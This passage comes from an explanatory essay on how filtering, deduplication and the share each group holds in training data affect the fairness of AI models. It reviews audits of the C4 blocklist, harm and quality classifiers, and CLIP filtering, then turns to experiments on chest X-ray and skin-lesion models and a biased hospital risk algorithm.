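The team also estimated each page's dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent in white-aligned English. Afterwards, African American English made up 0.07 per cent of C4's pages. Its share before the blocklist, calculated from the removal rates, was only about 0.11 per cent, so most of the scarcity has another source. It could be the crawl, the other rules, or the dialect model, which may not recognise African American English in writing more formal than a tweet.

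### A 2026 audit of harm filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared C4's blocklist with three other filters that remove harmful text before pretraining. Hatebase is a list of slurs, while Dolma's classifier and HateBERT are models that score text for abuse. The team also tested three moderation models, which check what people type into a finished chatbot and what it replies. These were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from a research project.

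The sentences came from 102,727 English pages in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The team used word lists and a public database of well-known people to pick out sentences that mentioned someone of a particular gender or region. The table gives the percentage of these sentences that each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
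| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and moderation models flag marginalised groups too often. For transgender people, this holds for the three moderation models but only one filter, the blocklist. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

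The percentages also cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The blocklist's 76.8 per cent is its share of the flagged sentences about transgender people, not the chance that it would remove any such sentence from the crawl. For example, the filters might flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 250 of 1,000 about cisgender people. If the blocklist accounted for 77 of the 100 and 121 of the 250, its rates would match those in the table, but it would have removed more of the sentences about cisgender people. Nothing suggests that the real numbers look like this, but the published rates do not rule it out. Dodge and colleagues' dialect figures do not have this problem, since they cover every page that reached the blocklist.

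The regional results need even more caution. The blocklist flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 per cent, but a batch of near-identical advertisements could produce rates that high. Seven of the 17 regions also had fewer than 50 sentences, and the team left those regions out of its main analysis.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those flagged by a filter and 91.3 per cent of those flagged by a moderation model. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as how to examine a wart. They also found harmful material that the filters had missed, including an advertisement for sexual webcam shows that passed all four.

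The team chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the filters and moderation models disagreed. Those are likely to be the hard cases, so 88.5 per cent is not an estimate of the filters' error rate on the web. Two students also cannot represent the range of opinion about offensive language. They agreed on 85 per cent of sentences, which gives a score of 0.46 after allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

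### Quality classifiers

Many developers also want to keep well-written pages and drop poor ones, which requires some measure of quality. OpenAI's solution for GPT-3 was to train a classifier to tell a set of reference texts from random Common Crawl pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit as the reference texts. The classifier counts the words and short phrases in a page, multiplies each count by a weight it has learned, and turns the total into a probability:

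P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …))

Here *c*₁ is the count of the first word or phrase, *w*₁ its weight, and *b* a constant. The result measures only how much a page resembles the reference texts.

To find out whose writing scores well, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They compared each school's average score with census data on its area. Scores were higher for larger schools and for those in richer, better-educated and more urban places.

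The individual effects were modest. With other factors equal, the average score was 1 percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the proportion of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. The gap between a wholly rural county and a wholly urban one was about 7 points. Together, the factors explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools. The number of articles a developer would lose also depends on where the developer sets the cut-off score.

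Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Some of the difference between schools may therefore come from what their students choose to write about.

The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

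Newer classifiers, such as those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, define quality differently, so the school-newspaper results may not hold for them. A broader study, *AboutMe* (2024) by Lucy and colleagues, applied many language and quality filters to website creators' descriptions of themselves. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) by Hong, Kohno and colleagues, that study found that removal rates differed by topic and region.

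Another kind of filter needs no reference texts and simply removes whatever is unusual. The one that Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, propose gives each document two scores, of which the more revealing here is an average:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

In this formula, *p*₁ is the frequency of the document's first token in the whole dataset, *p*₂ is the frequency of its second, and so on. The filter discards documents whose scores are furthest from the median. Strings of random symbols score very low, but so does good writing in a language that is rare in the dataset.

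Seo and colleagues added Chinese Wikipedia articles to a collection of English web text. When the volume of Chinese text was 1 per cent of the English, nearly all of it fell among the most extreme tenth of documents. Above 20 per cent, only about a tenth of it did, as would happen by chance. They regard this as an advantage, since a model cannot learn a language from very few examples. But filtering on this basis would keep small language communities out of the dataset, because the filter removes the largest share of text from the languages that have the least.

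### Duplicates

Web pages copy one another, and developers remove the copies so that a model does not train on the same news story or privacy notice thousands of times. To find copied pictures, a program converts each picture into a list of numbers and compares the lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. In *FineVision*, a collection of 24 million training samples for models that handle pictures and text, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) treated two pictures as near-copies if the lists representing them had a similarity of at least 0.95.

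Wiedmann and colleagues do not report how removing duplicates affected different groups of people. In principle, it could raise or lower a group's share of the data. Suppose a group wrote 5 of every 100 pages, all original, and half of the other 95 are copies. Removing the copies would raise the group's share from 5 to 9.5 per cent. But a group whose pages follow a template, such as village notices that differ only in their dates, could lose most of those pages.

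### Matching pictures with captions

Image datasets are also filtered using a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which converts a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers. The filter keeps the pair if the cosine similarity of the two lists is high enough. This removes pairs with captions like "image 042". But CLIP was trained on English captions, and a well-matched pair may score low only because the thing pictured or the language of the caption was rare in its training data.

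Hong and colleagues examined this filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, keeping the top 30 per cent, as DataComp's makers had. In a sample of the pool, 35.5 per cent of captions were in English, and 48 per cent of those passed the filter. English captions would therefore make up about 57 per cent of the filtered data, and captions in other languages must have passed only about 20 per cent of the time. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed less often than those with other identity terms.

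Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of the pictures and kept the roughly 11,000 that showed a single face. Among these images, the dataset filter reduced the share of faces that the software labelled female from about 41 to 38 per cent. Girls and young women outnumbered boys and young men before filtering and passed the filter more often, while older women were fewer than older men and passed less often.

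Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups with a small share of the raw data lose proportionally more of it. This changes the data, whereas bias amplification happens inside a trained model. The study's results for race do not follow the pattern. The faces were grouped by similarity to photographs of people who had stated their own race. White faces were two-thirds of the total, but the group labelled Black passed the filter most often, followed by the Latino, white and Asian groups.

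Both methods guess at people's identities, and the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The pass rates also do not show that CLIP reacts to the people in the pictures. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, probably because they sell pictures by describing them accurately, and a group that rarely appears on these sites would have a low pass rate under any test of captions. When Hong and colleagues considered only English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and sometimes disappeared.

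The same CLIP model also filtered LAION-400M and LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators. A developer who switched from one of these to DataComp would find much the same omissions, so a shared filter can centralise curation even across separate datasets.

### Whether filtering changes the trained model

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the language filter by training models on filtered and unfiltered data, whereas the audits of C4, the GPT-3 classifier and DataComp examined data without training models this way. The team trained CLIP-style models on three versions of a Google collection of image-caption pairs: pairs with English captions only, pairs from the whole world, and the worldwide pairs with their captions translated into English. Every model trained on 10 billion pairs, and the team repeated each run three times. The table shows the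 percentage of images the models identified correctly.

| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only models sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for Western ones, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. They did best on ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly Western, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that the filter had improved the model.

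On Dollar Street, the English-only models were right on 29.9 per cent of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4 per cent from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide, translated data, the gap was 27.4 points. Because the models differed only in their training data, this is good evidence that the language filter widened the gap but was not its main cause, since about five-sixths of the gap remained without it.

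Wang and colleagues tested quality filters separately from the language filter. They trained models on three sets of 5 billion pairs: one filtered by CLIP, one filtered by a newly trained classifier, and a random sample of English pairs. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered set did best on standard, mostly Western tests, but models trained on either filtered set did worse than those trained on the random sample on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising objects and places from many countries.

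They also found that unfiltered data improve performance more on rare subjects than on common ones. One model made a single pass through 100 billion different pairs, and another made ten passes through a tenth of them, so both did the same amount of training. The first correctly identified the country where a Dollar Street picture was taken 41.7 per cent of the time, and the second 35.9 per cent. The extra variety made no significant difference on the standard tests.

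Unfiltered data still contains the biases of the web, and training on more of it did not reduce all of them. When Wang and colleagues had their models label random pictures "male" or "female", the models chose "male" about 85 per cent of the time, whether they had trained on 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs. The accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street also stayed at around 30 points.

There is less evidence about text. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but did not test this. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, as evidence that removing text with identity terms can make a model worse for the people those terms describe.

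### The case for filtering

A raw crawl contains a great deal of pornography and hate speech. In December 2023 LAION-5B went offline after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), as cited by Stranisci and colleagues, found that models produce less unsafe text when abusive text is filtered out of their training data, but score somewhat lower on benchmarks.

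Weaker filters would also harm people. Hong and colleagues point out that people use image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and that teenage girls are particular targets. Existing filters catch only part of the material that makes this possible. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs from DataComp's pool, which had already been filtered for sexual content, they found 211 sexually explicit captions. CLIP's caption test, which wasn't designed to remove sexual content, let through 11 of them.

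The other argument for filters is that they usually raise average scores. Seo and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on different halves of a 6-billion-token collection and gave them 20 tests. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, training on a random half gave an average of 5.8, and training on the half chosen by their own filter gave 9.2. All the other filters they tried also beat the random half. But a higher average can hide a loss on a rare kind of text. On the tests of mathematics and other symbolic problems, the random half did best, with 13.2 against 11.1 for their own filter. Seo and colleagues suspect that the filters had removed small but useful amounts of mathematics and computer code.

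Stricter filtering does not always improve even average performance. Wiedmann and colleagues had AI models rate the questions and answers in FineVision for relevance and other qualities, and got better results from keeping data with the full range of ratings than from filtering aggressively. However, they built FineVision from datasets that other researchers had already curated, so it had less poor-quality data to remove than a raw web crawl would.

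At least for the language filter, developers can keep most of the benefit with a smaller loss in accuracy. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on equal parts English-only and translated worldwide data. It identified 4.5 percentage points more of the landmarks than the English-only models and scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet. Pretraining on worldwide data and switching to English for the final stage gave a smaller landmark gain of about 2 points, with no loss on ImageNet. The reverse order, English first and worldwide data afterwards, gave a worse trade-off between the two tests.

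## How a group's share of the data affects accuracy for that group

The third premise of the case against centralised datasets is that a model's accuracy for a group depends on the group's share of the data. Without that dependence, a filter that halves a group's share would not harm the group. Some researchers have tested this premise by comparing accuracy for large and small groups within one dataset, which can show a correlation but not its cause. Others have trained the same kind of model many times on datasets of equal size, changing only how many examples come from each group, so any change in accuracy results from the groups' shares.

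### Group size and accuracy in chest X-rays

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained the same type of model separately on several public collections of chest X-rays. Three record patients' age and sex: CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. The table gives each group's share of the images and the model's score for that group, averaged over six labels such as pneumonia. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the label above a random image without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

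| Group | CheXpert: share, score | ChestX-ray14: share, score | PadChest: share, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 6.3%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 31.1%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746 | 11.9%, 0.612 | 62.6%, 0.824 |
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798 | 45.4%, 0.901 | 52.9%, 0.913 |
| Men | 65.6%, 0.853 | 54.6%, 0.933 | 47.1%, 0.958 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that under-represented groups get worse results. In the two American collections, larger groups do have higher scores, for both age and sex. In PadChest, however, the oldest patients outnumber the middle-aged by two to one but have a much lower score, and women are the majority but score below men. Middle-aged patients and men have the best scores in all three collections. Because they are also the largest groups in the American collections, those two collections cannot separate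 the effect of group size from the effects of age and sex.

In another study, models usually did best for a smaller group. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write a radiologist's report from an X-ray. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, the models almost always wrote their best reports for Black patients, although the training data had fewer than half as many Black patients as white ones. On PadChest, no model did best for the over-65s, who were by far the largest age group.

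Case mix could explain part of this. According to the radiologists' reports, 82 per cent of the Black patients in the Boston test set had fluid around the lungs, against 78 per cent of the white patients, so a model that reports fluid too readily would be right more often for the Black patients. The comparison also included general-purpose models such as Alibaba's Qwen, whose earlier training data may have had a very different mix of patients.

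Neither study shows how changing a group's share would affect accuracy, because groups of different sizes also differ in their illnesses, the machines that took their images and how often their labels are wrong. Black patients in Boston, for example, might have had even better reports if the dataset had contained more of their X-rays.

### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that links a group's error to the make-up of the training data:

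loss for group *g* ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The constant σ_g² sets its size, and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks. If p is 0.5, four times as many examples from the group halve it. The second term, with its own constant τ_g² and exponent q, is the error that examples from anyone can reduce. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects, for instance because some X-rays are too blurred to read.

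Accuracy for a group can depend on data from both inside and outside that group. Suppose a model predicts lung capacity from height, and each extra centimetre adds the same amount in two groups, but one group starts from a lower baseline. Data from both groups help to estimate the effect of height, but only a group's own data can be used to estimate its baseline. Rolf and colleagues show that, for models of this form, the error from estimating the baseline shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples from the group.

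If group membership makes no difference to the task, σ_g is zero and the allocation does not matter. If the developer trains a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero because other groups' data do not contribute. The formula does not work for a group with no examples, because the first term would be infinite. Rolf and colleagues applied it only above a minimum of 50 to 2,500 examples per group, depending on the dataset.

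### The allocation with the lowest average error

Suppose a curator can afford n examples and wants the lowest average loss over a population in which group *g* has the share γ_g. If α_g is the group's allocation, then n_g = α_g n. The second and third terms of the formula do not depend on the allocation, so the curator needs to minimise only the sum over all groups of

γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p)

At the best allocation, swapping an example from one group for an example from another cannot lower the average. One more example must therefore bring the same benefit whichever group it comes from. Differentiating the expression above shows that this benefit is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−p−1). Setting it equal for every group gives

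best α_g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

and dividing each group's value by the total makes the allocations add up to 1.

The exponent 1/(p+1) is less than 1, so it brings unequal shares closer together. If σ_g² is the same for every group, any group below the average size should have at least its population share of the data, and usually more. This is because the first few hundred examples from a group reduce its error much more than the same number would for a group that already has thousands.

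In an invented example, 10,000 training examples are divided between two groups that make up 10 and 90 per cent of the population. With p = q = 0.5, σ² = τ² = 1 and δ = 0.05 for both groups, the small group's value is 0.1^(2/3), or 0.215, and the large group's is 0.9^(2/3), or 0.932. The small group's best share of the training data is therefore 0.215 / (0.215 + 0.932), or about 19 per cent.

| Small group's allocation | Its loss | Large group's loss | Average loss |
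|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.0790 |
| 10% (its population share) | 0.092 | 0.071 | 0.0726 |
| 19% (lowest average) | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.0723 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.0741 |

Raising the small group's share of the data from 10 to 19 per cent cuts its loss from 0.092 to 0.083, and the average loss also falls slightly, from 0.0726 to 0.0723. Beyond 19 per cent, further increases lower the small group's loss but raise the average. Equal shares close the gap between the groups completely. Between 10 and 50 per cent, the small group's loss falls by about a fifth, while the average barely changes.

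The formula also implies that a group can get better accuracy from a small share of a large pooled dataset than from a small dataset of its own. With the same constants, a group that supplies 1 per cent of a million examples has 10,000 of its own and a loss of 0.061. If its members built a separate dataset of 1,000 examples, all from the group, their loss would be 0.113. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that other people's data never make a model worse for the group.

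### Testing the formula on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues ran experiments on pictures of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions from patients above and below 55, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more and less schooling, and American census records of women and men. For each dataset, they kept the training set the same size, varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100 per cent, and repeated this ten times.

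A group's error generally fell as its share of the training data rose, but the average error over both groups changed little across the middle of the range. The average rose sharply only in the two image datasets, and only near the extremes. In the skin-lesion dataset, the sharp rise came when older patients supplied less than 20 per cent of the images. In the other three datasets, too, the lowest average error came from a mixture of both groups. The best mixture was much the same whether or not the team gave a scarce group's examples extra weight in training.

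The benefit of more examples varied widely between groups. For animal pictures the fitted value of p was 0.47, so doubling the number of pictures would cut the group-specific part of the error by 28 per cent. The same calculation gives a cut of 13 per cent for older patients in the skin data, where p was 0.20, and about 1 per cent for women in the census data, where p was 0.018.

These estimates are fragile because quite different constants can fit the same results almost equally well. In one test, the team fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of each genre, then calculated which mixture in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews would minimise the error for the worse-off genre. Over ten repetitions with different pilot samples, the recommended allocation for one genre ranged from 0.002 to 82 per cent. The recommendations still did better on average than equal shares or population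 shares, but a curator who ran only one pilot study could get very bad advice. The fitted exponents also differed between groups, whereas the rule for the best allocation assumes that they are equal.

One result contradicts the formula, which implies that removing data can never help. The skin-lesion images came from several medical studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and every SONIC image showed a benign lesion. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, the model's score on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. Similarly, one dominant source in a dataset that many developers share could reduce accuracy for everyone whose images look different, even if none of their own images are missing.

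### Groups whose share hardly matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested more groups on more kinds of data. They used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, in which the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, as well as images of skin lesions, online comments that might be abusive, and coloured handwritten digits. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned it on 11 further sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

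The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share of the fine-tuning data changed. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so increasing a group's share from 0 to 100% raised its accuracy by 0 to 14 percentage points. The table gives average slopes for pairs of groups, in percentage points. In one version of the experiment, the researchers adjusted only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into an answer, and in the other they adjusted the whole model.

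| Pair of groups | Last layer only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: women and men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| X-rays: white and non-white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| X-rays: under and over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| X-rays: side and frontal view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Skin: women and men | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Skin: under and over 50 | −1.1 | 4.9 |
| Skin: different image sources | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin: two random halves | −0.1 | −1.0 |
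| Comments: sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Alloula and colleagues say age had no effect in chest X-rays, because the model was as accurate for older patients when the fine-tuning data included none of them as when it included only them. When they fine-tuned the whole model, there was a small difference of 0.9 points between these two extremes. Sex and ethnicity had even less effect in X-rays. In skin images, however, sex made a difference of nearly 6 points, so the importance of balancing men and women depends on the task.

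The total number of images was fixed, so each added image of an older patient replaced one of a younger patient. A slope of zero therefore means the two were interchangeable, and more images of either kind might still have helped. The broad groups could also hide differences within them, for example between Black and Asian patients in the non-white group.

Some of the contrast between X-rays and skin images may come from the experimental design. The X-ray models had trained on 33,237 images before fine-tuning on 22,353, while the skin models had trained on only 2,000 before fine-tuning on 3,184. A model with less earlier training has more left to learn from fine-tuning. Comparisons within one dataset, such as sex against viewing angle in X-rays, do not have this problem.

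Alloula and colleagues had the same trouble fitting Rolf and colleagues' 2021 formula to their results. For women in the X-ray data, the estimate of τ was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. Straight lines gave steadier estimates but obscured changes at the ends of the range. The slopes were on average about twice as steep between 0 and 10 per cent and between 90 and 100 per cent. The first few examples from a group matter more than later additions, as the formula would predict.

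### Why some groups need their own examples

To explain the differences, Alloula and colleagues looked at what happens inside a model. The earlier layers convert each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer calculates the answer from that list. If pictures of older and younger patients with fluid around the lungs produce similar lists, a last layer that works for one group will work for the other. But the same disease looks different from the front and from the side, and if the two views produce different lists, the last layer needs examples of both. The team's latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the training data matters more when the model represents its members differently from other people with the same diagnosis.

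In the experiment with coloured digits, the model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, which depends on its shape and not its colour. Representations of digits above and below 5 were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. When the team removed the low digits from fine-tuning, accuracy on them dropped sharply, but removing digits of one colour made little difference to accuracy on that colour. All the groups were the same size, had the same mixture of odd and even digits and started with the same accuracy, so none of these factors can explain the difference.

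The hypothesis has a theorem behind it. The theorem measures separation by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in any given region. It is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that, among people with the same true diagnosis, the distance between two groups is at most ε. Now take two models that differ only in their last layers, which the developer trained with different allocations. Then

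|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

where A₁ and A₂ are the two models' overall accuracies, and A₁(g) and A₂(g) are their accuracies for group *g*.

A last layer divides all possible representations into a region where it predicts "disease" and a region where it predicts "no disease". Since the two groups fall into any region with nearly equal probability, each model's accuracy for either group must be within ε of its overall accuracy. Changing the allocation can therefore change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the difference between the two models' overall accuracies. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.01, the limit is 0.05.

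The theorem assumes that the representations stay fixed, which is true if the developer trains only the last layer but generally not if the whole model changes. It implies that groups that are close together are insensitive to allocation, but not that groups that are far apart are sensitive. The limit is also loose in practice. For most groups it allowed changes of up to 25 percentage points, and for the skin images more than 50, whereas the average slopes for the X-rays, skin images and comments never exceeded 2 points when the team trained only the last layer. The team also measured the distance for each number in the list separately and averaged the results, which can miss differences in how the numbers combine and so understate ε.

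The stronger support for the hypothesis comes from experiments. Groups with more separate representations tended to be more sensitive to allocation, including when the team trained the whole model and the theorem's assumption no longer held. The correlations in those tests ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The skin data had only five pairs of groups, one of them random, so a correlation there is weak evidence.

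Alloula and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity depended on a group's share of the earlier training data, the model's accuracy for the group before fine-tuning, or how common the condition was in the group. These simpler explanations did less well. A group's earlier share did not reliably predict sensitivity in any of the three real datasets, which casts some doubt on the common advice to collect more data from whichever group is scarce. Accuracy before fine-tuning predicted sensitivity strongly for the comments and moderately for the X-rays, but not for the skin images, so it may still be part of the explanation.

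The team also tried to change the separation directly by adding a penalty during the first stage of training that pushed X-rays taken from different angles towards similar representations. The average slope for five pairs of groups fell from 1 percentage point to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. However, overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4 to 73.7 per cent, and a model may respond less to its fine-tuning data because it has become worse at the task.

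In a more practical test, they fine-tuned two large X-ray models built by other teams, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing the data by viewing angle or type of scan raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity made little difference. A hospital with money for a few thousand more scans might help its patients more by varying the viewing angle or type of scan than by matching their demographics, at least for this task and when fine-tuning this kind of model.

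### Controlled experiments from 2026

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with exact proportions of each sex and age group. They drew on 35,884 images from a public archive, with no more than one per identifiable patient, and tested the models on balanced sets. When they varied age, they kept the numbers of men and women equal so that an effect of sex could not be mistaken for an effect of age.

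Raumanns and colleagues found that models classified skin lesions most accurately for each sex when the training images came from that sex. Adding images of men improved accuracy for men even when most of the images still came from women. Accuracy was highest for younger patients and declined with age, whatever the age proportions in the training data, possibly because lesions on older skin are harder to classify. The researchers conclude that imbalance in the training data is the main cause of the accuracy gap between the sexes, but not of the gap between age groups.

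That conclusion is compatible with the 4.9-point slope that Alloula and colleagues found for age in skin images, because the slope measures how much a group gains from its own data, while Raumanns and colleagues asked whether the gap closes. More images of older patients could raise accuracy for them and still leave it below the level for younger patients. The patterns Raumanns and colleagues found also changed when they tested their models on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on a separate set of specialist skin images from Italy, so the effect of a given allocation may differ between clinics.

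Even a large imbalance may do little harm if the dataset is big enough. In a 2022 study cited by Raumanns and colleagues, Sies and colleagues tested a commercial skin-cancer program whose training data came mostly from men. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the sexes on a balanced test set. One explanation is that a dataset that large still contained plenty of women.

*Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that detect faked videos of people talking. Four detectors were trained on balanced and imbalanced sets, each with 2,371 real and 2,372 fake videos, and tested on the same balanced set. The balanced set had equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each of four ethnic groups and six age groups. Training on balanced data generally improved overall detection and narrowed the gaps between groups.

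For the detector TALL, balanced data raised the overall score from 0.990 to 0.999 on the measure used for the X-ray models. A measure of the difference in false alarms between groups fell from 49 to 27 per cent. The largest gain came under a strict setting that allows only one false alarm per thousand real videos, where the share of fakes TALL caught rose from 68 to 90 per cent. But the benchmark's test set has only about 296 real videos, so the strict setting permits no false alarms at all, and the result depends on the single real video that looks most like a fake to the detector.

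The comparison may also have changed more than each group's share of the data. The benchmark has 2,964 real videos and reserves 80 per cent of them, or about 2,371, for training. A balanced training set of that size would use all of them, so an imbalanced set of the same size would need repeats or videos from elsewhere. Some of the improvement could then come from the quality or variety of the videos.

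### Missing from fine-tuning and missing from pretraining

The most important limit on what these experiments show about centralised datasets is that Alloula and colleagues' main tests changed only the fine-tuning data. Even when a group's allocation was 0 per cent, the model had already trained on a random sample of the same hospital's patients, in which the group appeared at its normal frequency. The flat line for older patients therefore shows that a developer can leave them out of fine-tuning without much loss, but not that the developer could also have left them out of the first dataset.

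Under this hypothesis, how the fine-tuning data is divided between two groups has little effect when the model already represents them alike. The make-up of the pretraining data could matter more, because it shapes those representations. If the pretraining data had no X-rays of very old patients, the model might never have learned to distinguish disease from normal ageing in their lungs, and a developer who trained only the last layer could not correct this.

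Alloula and colleagues came closer to this situation when they trained models in a single stage, so that a group at 0 per cent was absent from all of the hospital data. A given change in allocation then changed the loss about ten times as much as when they adjusted only the last layer. Separation still predicted which groups were sensitive to allocation. However, these models were small and learned one task from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples.

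The closest evidence at the scale of a real pretraining dataset is Pouget and colleagues' comparison of English-only and worldwide image-caption pairs. Training on the worldwide pairs slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes. But the two datasets differed in countries, objects and caption style at once, so the comparison measures the effect of the English-only filter rather than the effect of any one group's share of the data.

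## Causes of unequal accuracy other than too little data

A dataset can include every group in the right proportion and still produce an unfair model. If doctors tend to miss a disease in women, for example, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to miss it too, even if half the patients are women. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Fair Lunch* that a model with no errors on its training data would still reproduce such faults. This suggests that the curator of a centralised dataset could correct every group's share of the data and still leave much of the unfairness in place.

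### A label that measures the wrong thing

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to predict who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and included their risk scores, diagnoses, test results and bills. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3 per cent for its programme.

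At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

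The software did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons why Black patients received less care, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

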